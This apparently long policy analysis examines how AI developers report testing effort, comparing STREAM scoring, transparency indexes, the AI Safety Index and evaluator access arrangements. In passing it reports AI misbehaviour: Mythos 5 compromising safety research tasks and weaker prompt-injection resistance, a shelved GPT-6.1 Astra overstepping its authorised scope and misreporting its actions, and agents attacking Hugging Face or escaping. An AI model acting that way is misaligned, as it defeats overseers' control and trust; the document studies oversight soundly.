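The scores below are an illustration, not an official STREAM assessment. They cover Anthropic's crop-protection exercise from June 2026, in which six two-person teams worked with Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Version 1 of STREAM is for benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to matter for human studies too. The table therefore applies its human-baseline criteria to the participants. It omits criterion 5.i-b because the exercise had no group working without the model.

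The strict score gives credit only for what Anthropic states outright. The generous score also accepts what a reader could reasonably infer.

| Criterion | What Anthropic reports | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.i Model version | Final Mythos 5, with its safeguards only implied | 0 | 1 |
| 3.ii Safeguards | The task was not prone to refusals, but no list of active safeguards | 0 | 1 |
| 3.iii Elicitation | A language-model specialist on each team; generally extended thinking, web search and research tools | 0 | 0.5 |
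| 4.ii Runs | Six teams, but no measure of uncertainty for their scores | 0 | 0 |
| 5.i-a People | Six PhD-level biologists and their fields, but not how the company recruited them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5.i-c Conditions | 16 hours and the tools above, but no incentives or record of time actually spent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6.iv Time to interpret results | Not stated | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 7** | | **1** | **3.5** |

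Most of the difference comes from the first two rows. If testers used the released version of a model, a report that meets the minimum for criterion 3.i earns the full point, so a grader can only give 0 or 1. Anthropic identifies the version as the final Mythos 5, but a strict grader would also want to know which safeguards were running.

Graders could even record the wrong model version. Anthropic writes in its overview of the biology tests that the crop-protection exercise used the final model. A few pages later, it writes that participants in the human-run evaluations "generally" used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The two statements are compatible, but a grader who read only the second would probably assume that the crop-protection teams had used the snapshot.

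Anthropic could raise the score considerably by adding a few sentences that state which safeguards were on, how it recruited the participants, whether it paid them, how many hours they actually worked, and how long its decision-makers had to study the results. These additions would require no further testing and would make the exercise easier to judge, although it would still have only six teams.

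### What the scores leave out

A developer could do very little testing and still score well. If it gave two teams a weak prompt and an hour each, then described this in detail with a suitably wide margin of error, it could earn all seven points. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn against using their standard to judge whether a model is safe, since a report can meet it even if the evaluations are badly flawed. Similarly, in the survey of 20 reports, an evaluator would have received full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed its work and justified this.

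A checklist can't be used to detect wrong information either. A grader who checked only whether the GPT-6 Astra card contained health scores would have given it the same credit before and after OpenAI corrected them.

Detailed criteria can also reward length. Under STREAM, up to 18 criteria apply to each test and five more apply once per report, so a developer that ran ten tests might have to address 185 items. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden by providing a three-page template and letting developers describe shared methods once. They also found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Still, a reader would have to find the important items among the rest. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that evaluators often lack.

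*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues for much shorter reports. It describes existing documents as too slow to write and too technical for many readers, and raises concerns about "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or methodologically weak. It proposes that developers display a brief summary of the abilities tested, the benchmarks, the scores and the prompting method wherever people can get the model. This summary would be easier to use, but it has no fields for working time, staffing or the number of runs. Linking a short summary to a fuller record would probably serve readers better than either document alone.

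Developers may also tailor their reports to the checklist. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming, and STREAM replaces vague questions with specific ones to try to prevent this. For example, it asks developers to describe the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key. An empty sentence is less likely to satisfy that requirement than a general question about how they developed the test.

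Specific questions don't solve the problem of missing tests, however, because STREAM's criteria apply only to the evaluations that appear in a report. A developer that meets 80% of the criteria on three tests and 20% on a fourth averages 65%. If it leaves the fourth test out of the report, its average rises to 80%, even though readers learn less. Graders could reduce the incentive to leave tests out by also checking each report against the tests that the developer published for its previous model or promised in its safety framework.

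Some work is hard to score because it does not appear in published documents. Reuel and colleagues chose not to score decisions such as pilot runs and fixes made partway through a test. They suggest that evaluators document these in other ways, such as by registering their plans in advance.

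## How do company scorecards rate these disclosures?

None of the main company scorecards awards marks for how long a developer tested a model or how many people tested it. The two broadest cover related subjects, such as outside testing and, in one case, elicitation. Both place Anthropic first among the companies building frontier models, though with middling marks.

### Stanford's transparency index

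The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main AI models, from training data to economic effects. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

Seven companies wrote transparency reports for the researchers to score. The researchers prepared the other six reports themselves, including Anthropic's, using AI agents to help with the search and checking each item by hand. Companies also had a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more. Interest has dropped, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report as 30%, down from 74% in 2024. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

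The table combines scores from the paper with scores from AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*, AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, and *Do know about the AI transparency index?*. The models come from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company | Model | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
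|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
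| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower. But the researchers had also changed many of the indicators, which may explain some of the drop.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the rest averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the effort companies put into the exercise considerably affects their scores. Companies that already value openness may also be more willing to write a report. Anthropic didn't write one, yet it outscored four companies that did.

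Eight of the 100 indicators cover testing of a model's abilities and risks. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's score on each for o3, a model from April 2025.

| What the developer must disclose | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests, by the time of release | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
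| Which risks it considered | 1 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 0 |
| Who tested the model before release, on what terms and for what payment | 0 |
| Which parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 1 |

OpenAI earned four of these eight points, a higher rate than its 35 out of 100 overall. Anthropic must have earned at least the same four, because Wan and colleagues name only two indicators on which OpenAI did better, and neither is among these eight. Anthropic can't have earned more than seven, because no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its test questions and training data.

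None of the eight points depends on effort. To earn the point for risk tests, a developer must publish precise results for most of the risks it lists, regardless of how long its staff spent on the tests.

Three other indicators come closer to covering testing effort. They concern how long the company took to build the model, how it divided computing power between teams, and how many people each team had. OpenAI scored zero on all three. Full disclosure might reveal the safety team's size or its share of the computing power, but those figures would cover everything the team did, so readers still couldn't tell how much went into testing.

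Even yes-or-no scoring involves judgement. OpenAI cited the same passage about outside testers for two indicators, both of which ask for figures on every organisation involved. The scorer withheld the point for one indicator because the list might be incomplete, but awarded it for the other.

### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators to grade nine companies on their safety practices as well as their disclosures. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compiled grading sheets from system cards, research papers, news reports and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

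Testing falls mainly under the Risk Assessment domain. Its six indicators are tests of dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of a company's own tests, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and gave each company a single grade for the domain, so no company has a separate grade for elicitation or dangerous-capability tests. The grading sheets show what evidence the experts had.

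The table shows how many of five risk areas each company tested: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment, and manipulation. An area counts as tested if the sheets describe any test of it, however small, as part of the company's risk assessment.

| Company and model | Risk areas tested | Elicitation reported | Risk Assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | Extended thinking, tools, helpful-only version | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
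| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 4 | Repeated attempts, tools, version with fewer refusals | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | Extended thinking, tools, multi-turn questioning | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 4 | Repeated attempts, tools, helpful-only version | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | 0 | None | F | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 | None | F | D− (0.87) |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 4 | Helpful-only version | D− | F (0.65) |
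| DeepSeek, V4 | 0 | None | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0 | None | F | F (0.33) |

On the institute's scale for this domain, a C means partial assessments with uneven elicitation and little outside input. The top three companies each received a C+, but the institute names OpenAI as the leader, so OpenAI's unrounded score must be slightly higher.

Two experts thought OpenAI had covered the broadest range of risks. This is puzzling because the sheets list manipulation tests for Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not for OpenAI. The experts may have meant the number of tests within each area or the number of outside organisations that took part. Readers can't check, because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

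The elicitation evidence has the same limitation. On the hacking test Cybench, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 ten attempts per challenge, while Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts with Muse Spark. The experts had both figures, but the published grades don't show whether Meta got any credit for the extra attempts.

The sheet credits Google DeepMind with techniques from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, because the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to that report. The newer card describes little more than the use of a mode with extra reasoning. Google would have lost most of this credit under the STREAM checklist, which requires a report to contain the details itself.

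### What has changed since the winter edition

The Future of Life Institute released the previous edition of its scorecard on December 2, 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Its elicitation sheet has entries for only three of eight companies. The institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for the other five, including Meta and xAI. By summer, Meta and xAI had both reported something, and the companies without entries were DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the newly added Mistral.

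Meta changed the most. In its winter sheet on dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with tests on weapons and hacking for Llama 4, but found few details about how Meta ran them and nothing on AI research or misalignment. For Muse Spark, Meta described its tools, the number of attempts and the versions it tested. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth, but the better testing reports can explain only part of that rise.

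Risk Assessment is only a sixth of the overall score. The other domains cover subjects such as whistleblowing, military use and the company's position on regulation. If Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade went from C+ to A, its overall score would rise by at most 0.28, from 2.66 to 2.94 (a B−). News reports such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give the overall grades, which are a poor guide to how well a company tests its models.

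The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting it on June 3, six days before Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which might well have raised Anthropic's grade. One of the experts' main criticisms was that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. By the time the index came out in July, Anthropic had reported a chemistry trial with a comparison group. The June card also describes work by METR and several red-teaming firms, whereas the sheet for Opus 4.7 lists UK AISI as the only outside tester.

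Every company was also criticized over independent review. The sheets record no case in which outsiders checked whether a company had run its own safety evaluations properly and drawn reasonable conclusions. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. That check may not involve judging the quality of their tests.

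### What companies told the institute about time and staff

The survey for the AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring testing time. One question covers the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both chose "more than two weeks", and the next option up was "more than three weeks". Anthropic and Meta returned the survey but didn't answer this question. Z.ai had not commissioned any outside testing, and the other four companies didn't return the survey.

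Three weeks contain at most 15 business days, fewer than the 20 in AEF-1 and the EU Code, though those 20 days cover more than access. More importantly, the question covers only the tester with the longest access. SecureBio, for example, had only eight days with GPT-5.5. The survey would be more informative if it also covered the shortest access, or included a figure for each tester.

It is also slightly unclear which model OpenAI's answer is about. The printed form lists GPT-5 and other older models, but OpenAI's reply to a neighbouring question is about GPT-5.5.

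The survey also asks how many full-time technical staff are on each safety team. Only Z.ai gave a figure, which was more than ten people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size. Even complete answers would not show how many people tested a particular model or for how long.

These answers give the experts some evidence about effort, but neither time nor staffing has its own indicator or score. Z.ai received an F in Risk Assessment despite its headcount, because it had reported almost nothing about its tests.

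In its survey response, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model's system card did not mention them. The institute still credited the company in its grading sheet with describing all such changes. Google had argued that its fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro met that standard, and the institute seems to have accepted this. The survey appendix also prints Google's answer in OpenAI's column, probably by mistake, since the answer refers to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

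Companies also disclosed when outside testing took place. OpenAI's outside testers finished after many of the company's own teams had started using the model, while Meta's finished before that stage. If OpenAI's model could cause harm inside the company, such as by sabotaging research, the outside tests would have come too late to prevent some of it.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. Companies can add evidence through the survey, but in describing its method, the institute doesn't mention any way for them to challenge a grade.

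### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, examined a single card in more depth. It compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the results, which concern the quality of the documentation, not the safety of the models. The summary gives findings rather than grades and includes no reply from Anthropic.

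The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or on settings that the public can't use. Others need a lot of computing power. Putting more computing power into a test makes it more thorough, but fewer outsiders can then repeat it. A developer could make such a result easier to check by also publishing the score from a version of the test that needs less computing power.

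OpenAI and Google had similar problems. Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. But the researchers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data that it had included in earlier cards.

Their most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported safety regressions quietly, beneath reassuring headlines. They give three examples:

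- UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks
- the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads
- the model handled the risk of self-harm less well.

The first finding deserves attention, but a ratio alone doesn't show how large the problem is, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

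The regression on prompt injection doesn't appear in every test in the card. In Gray Swan's test with a hundred attempts, attackers succeeded less often against Mythos 5 than against either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8.

The criticism about self-harm seems only partly fair. Anthropic mentioned "some regressions" in the card's opening summary and wrote that an update to the instructions for its chat service had largely dealt with them. But this followed a general statement that the new models performed similarly to earlier ones, so a hurried reader could miss it. Simula's researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem industry-wide.

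They also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notifying the user. Outside testers might wrongly conclude that a model lacked an ability that the developer had deliberately weakened. On June 11, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised its description of the safeguards on AI development. According to the changelog, the safeguard now sends such requests to an Opus model instead.

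### Other trackers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, also rates AI companies and had updated its ratings as recently as July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It rates what companies promise in their published safety frameworks, not what they did for a particular model, so a company could score well by promising thorough tests even if it carried them out badly.

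Two trackers by Zach Stein-Perlman looked more closely at what companies did. AI Lab Watch followed their safety work more generally, and AISafetyClaims.org examined their safety claims. According to the institute, both were last updated in September 2025, so they are of little use for checking the cards of 2026, including those for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These projects are also not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of publications for its section on safety research. Agreement between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI about a company's framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two teams that gathered their evidence separately.

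### Where the rankings agree and conflict

Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index. The table ranks only these eight against one another.

| Company | Transparency index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 |
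| xAI | 8 | 6 |

The two rankings are fairly similar. Their rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Without DeepSeek, the correlation rises to 0.93.

DeepSeek's position probably depends on what each index measures. The company publishes its models' weights, and the transparency index awards points for open weights and for details of a model's design. The AI Safety Index has no such indicators, and its sheets list no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the transparency index's history, but most of those points are for things like training data and computing power, so the score doesn't mean that IBM tests for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than Anthropic.

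The transparency index scored Llama 4 and Grok 3, while the AI Safety Index used the later Muse Spark and Grok 4.1. Meta improved its reporting in between, which may explain why it overtook DeepSeek.

But scorecards that cover the same generation of models can still rank companies differently. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, OpenAI's best-documented test scored higher than Anthropic's or Google's. The transparency index puts Anthropic first, Google second and OpenAI third, probably because most of its indicators have nothing to do with testing.

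OpenAI and Google swap places between the two indexes, and in the AI Safety Index both get a C+ for Risk Assessment and a C overall. The gap between them is harder to explain because it is so small that different indicators, newer models or the experts' own judgement could each account for it. Anthropic's first place is more secure, but it has little to do with reporting testers' time. OpenAI and Google both answered the survey question about how long outsiders had access, and Anthropic left it blank.

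## Why is so much of the effort left unpublished?

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of their testing secret, but most of these reasons apply to the tests' contents, such as questions, attack methods and ways of making a model more dangerous. They seldom justify withholding how many days a test took or how many people ran it. Two concerns that do apply to these figures are that a precise number creates legal risk and that companies may start treating it as a target.

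### Dangerous details and secret questions

A detailed report on biological testing can help an attacker or alert people to a misuse they hadn't considered. A prompt that gets a model to fix a failed virus culture is hazardous in this way, but testers could withhold the prompt and still safely report that four people spent three weeks looking for it.

The time spent on a test is sensitive mainly when it is itself the finding. UK AISI's report of six hours with GPT-5.5 gave attackers a rough idea of how long an expert needed to break its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. This justifies delaying publication, but not withholding the information permanently.

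The hazard argument is weakest when a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less hazardous information to withhold. That conclusion also depends heavily on how hard testers looked for the ability. The forum notes that some experts want more transparency for such claims.

Test questions need protection because a later model might be trained on them, and its score would then mean little. The forum puts private datasets in its most restricted category, though it asks for one example question from each benchmark, redacted if necessary. Publishing the number of hours, testers or attempts would not reveal any of the questions.

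### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The forum's proposal is a useful guide to what companies might accept, because it reflects discussions among its member firms. It covers only biological evaluations and sorts information into three tiers:

- public, including the research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main results and limitations
- trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers, who may also see full threat models and detailed methods
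- private, for specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets, which only the developer and a few others with a direct need should see.

Some items can move to another tier depending on the results. Effort has no category of its own, so the table shows where each kind of figure would fit best.

| Detail about effort | Tier | Basis in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' expertise and experience with the model | Public | Listed under participant profiles |
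| Number of participants | Probably public | Reports should discuss statistical power, which is hard to do without it |
| Model tested | Public, unless naming it would expose a serious weakness | Listed, with that exception |
| Hours spent on elicitation | Possibly public | Suggested in a footnote |
| Elicitation techniques in detail | Trusted networks or private | Listed under model enhancements |
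| Access window, total working time, computing power | Not covered | None |

According to the footnote on elicitation, many experts wanted developers to publish their techniques, but the group didn't reach a consensus. The forum suggested that it may be appropriate to publish the level of effort, "e.g., number of hours spent", and restrict the details. An industry body therefore thought that hours could be safe to publish even in biology, where the hazards are among the most serious. But the proposal only permits disclosure, so a member can follow it without ever publishing its hours.

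### Trade secrets

Computing power is the most commercially sensitive measure of effort. If a developer published both the GPU-hours and the tokens used in a test, rivals could estimate how efficiently it runs its model, and so what the model costs to operate. Either figure alone reveals much less. OpenAI has already disclosed that it used 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

Competitors might also want to know the total size of a safety team, but they would learn little from the number of people who worked on one test. Withholding the length of an outside tester's access seems even less likely to protect a secret, since developers have published it for many models.

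### A submission in the German lobby register

The German parliament's lobby register contains *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page response to a draft of the EU Code of Practice. The document has no named author, but it takes the model providers' side throughout.

Its author objected to a proposed duty to give external evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and computing budgets. The author argued that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies gave selected assessors access on strict terms. The author wanted the Code to recognise other outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties.

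This objection is to providing the resources rather than publishing figures about them, but the two are connected because a company that must provide enough time can expect to be asked how much it provided. The final Code kept a duty, with exemptions, to give outside evaluators adequate time and computing power. Developers report on it to the AI Office, not to the public.

The submission also mentions trade secrets, but its examples are a model's architecture and training steps rather than the effort spent on testing. It warns that readers could misinterpret figures for the computing power used to run a model, because nobody has standardised how to track and report them. Readers could misinterpret figures for testing in the same way, since a new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one. A developer can prevent much of the confusion by naming the chip and stating what it counted.

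The author's complaint about paperwork is fair in some cases. The draft called for companies to assess every six months whether they were following their safety frameworks, and the author thought this would divert safety engineers into producing redundant documents. Recording effort takes much less work, because a team can note its dates and head count as it goes. Working hours are harder to record because staff divide their time between projects, but a rounded estimate would still be useful. Companies that have signed the Code already have to describe their evaluators' resources to the AI Office, so publishing a few of the same figures would take little extra work.

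### Could hours become a target?

The submission's best argument is against a proposal that developers commit a specific percentage of engineering hours to certain work. The author feared that this would lock in current methods and discourage automation. A company would seem less careful if it automated two weeks of manual red teaming and more careful if it padded its timesheets.

The argument is strongest against a quota. A company that only discloses its hours faces less pressure, at least until journalists or scorecards start ranking companies by them.

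Companies publish their testing hours selectively. Anthropic advertised "over 1,000 hours" of attacks when it launched Fable 5, although participants had spent those hours on a different model. Under voluntary reporting, a company can publish its most impressive total and leave out the rest. Companies would gain less from padding their hours if each total came with the number of distinct strategies tried.

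### Legal risk

A specific figure such as "400 hours" is easier to prove wrong than a phrase like "extensive testing." The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements may bring civil liability under SB 53, and it also advises companies to avoid excessive redaction. Because the law doesn't require companies to report testing hours, leaving them out carries little legal risk, but a company that publishes a wrong count might have to defend itself.

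This argument applies fully to effort figures, and it probably explains why some of them go unpublished. It is still a weak reason to publish nothing. SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company can give a range and define its terms. OpenAI has chosen to publish other precise safety figures. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports from a November 2026 company post that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI could presumably also state how many days its staff spent testing a model.

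### What secrecy costs

Lawmakers need this information to write sensible rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies disclosing their practices and public bodies checking them.

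For example, the EU Code and the evaluators' standard AEF-1 both use 20 business days as the testing time, but nobody can tell whether that is generous or far too short without figures from many evaluations.

OpenAI has made a similar case for openness. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that public reports by independent assessors can give people "a clearer view" of how labs manage risks.

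### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

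Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the newspaper's report did not identify the two evaluations.

Little else about the testing seems to have become public. These accounts contain no scores or dates, and they don't include the number of runs or testers. OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers can't tell whether the model failed badly in a brief test or narrowly in a long one. OpenAI published both a system card and a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it did release. In the overview, OpenAI mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, so it may have had a good deal of testing of GPT-6.1 Astra to report.

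The reporting rules help explain the difference. California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report are both tied to a model's release, so a shelved model needs neither. A shelved model can still cause harm inside a company or escape from it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* illustrates this danger with two incidents involving OpenAI's internal models.

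Silence about failures also makes successes harder to interpret. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing an imprecise test, and that a company tests five equally unsafe candidates. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If a company tested several versions of a model and released the one that passed, its system card might describe only the successful test. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and developers normally try to fix a model before testing it again. But readers need to know about earlier failures to judge how much weight to give a pass.

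The decision also reflects well on OpenAI because it shows that the company's tests can stop a launch, which passing results alone could not show. OpenAI could have strengthened that evidence by naming the two evaluations and publishing the scores and the number of runs, which would also have given readers a baseline for later models.

### Telling only a regulator

Companies can avoid most of the risks of publication by filing their figures confidentially, as signatories of the EU Code do with the AI Office. The public then can't check the figures and has to trust the regulator to notice a problem. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that California's law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has since passed a law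 on independent audits.

A regulator could also publish combined figures without naming companies, such as the median number of days outside testers had to test a model. Readers could then check whether testing periods were getting shorter across the industry, though not whether a particular model had received enough testing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to assess GPT-6.1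 Astra even though it never released the model.

Amodei wants companies to share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", so the public might not see it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal deployment. People could see whether a model had been through the process, but they could judge the quality of the testing only if the testers published their methods and resources. The principles, as Stanton reports them, set no minimum testing time.

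The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that any law could require a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Effort figures could make gaming a little harder, because an auditor can check claimed hours against staff records and computer logs.

### Letting evaluators speak for themselves

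Evaluators can publish their own account of the time and access they had, as AEF-1 encourages. The public can then see where it differs from the developer's account.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually six. The researchers disclosed that the amount of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. This disclosure is more useful than the number of days alone, because readers learn how the shortage of time affected the work.

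Such statements are less informative if the developer controls them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. That period has 16 weekdays, so the two researchers had at most 32 person-days if they took weekends off. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary could therefore check the dates and team size, but not whether anything important was missing.

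### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators could check effort much more directly, because they could see a company's records during testing. In September, Amodei proposed giving them continuing, employee-like access to verify whether companies follow their stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. One such practice is Anthropic's 14-day wait between training a model and letting it work on improving future models. Only someone inside the company could see how much testing took place during that wait.

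Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or about 520 working days if all six work full-time, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

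Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a supposedly two-week test took two days. Apollo could look for logs that confirm this, or ask OpenAI for an attestation and report any refusal.

Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, so its assessment is the most relevant to evaluation effort. But it can't publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI shelved another model, Transluce might know how thoroughly the company had tested it but couldn't tell the public.

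METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Critics also say the access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot see the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. Messages and informal conversations might reveal that a team had cut a test short, so both restrictions could make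 effort harder to check. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

### Published safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as a new company process. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

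The public can't check an internal review, but readers could learn more about effort from a published safety case than from a list of hours. The company would have to explain why its testing was sufficient. Suppose it argued that an agent stays within its authorised scope because testers saw no violations in 300 independent runs. Readers could work out that the true violation rate might still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent that did 1,000 similar tasks a day would overstep its scope ten times on average, and readers could ask why the company considered 300 runs enough.

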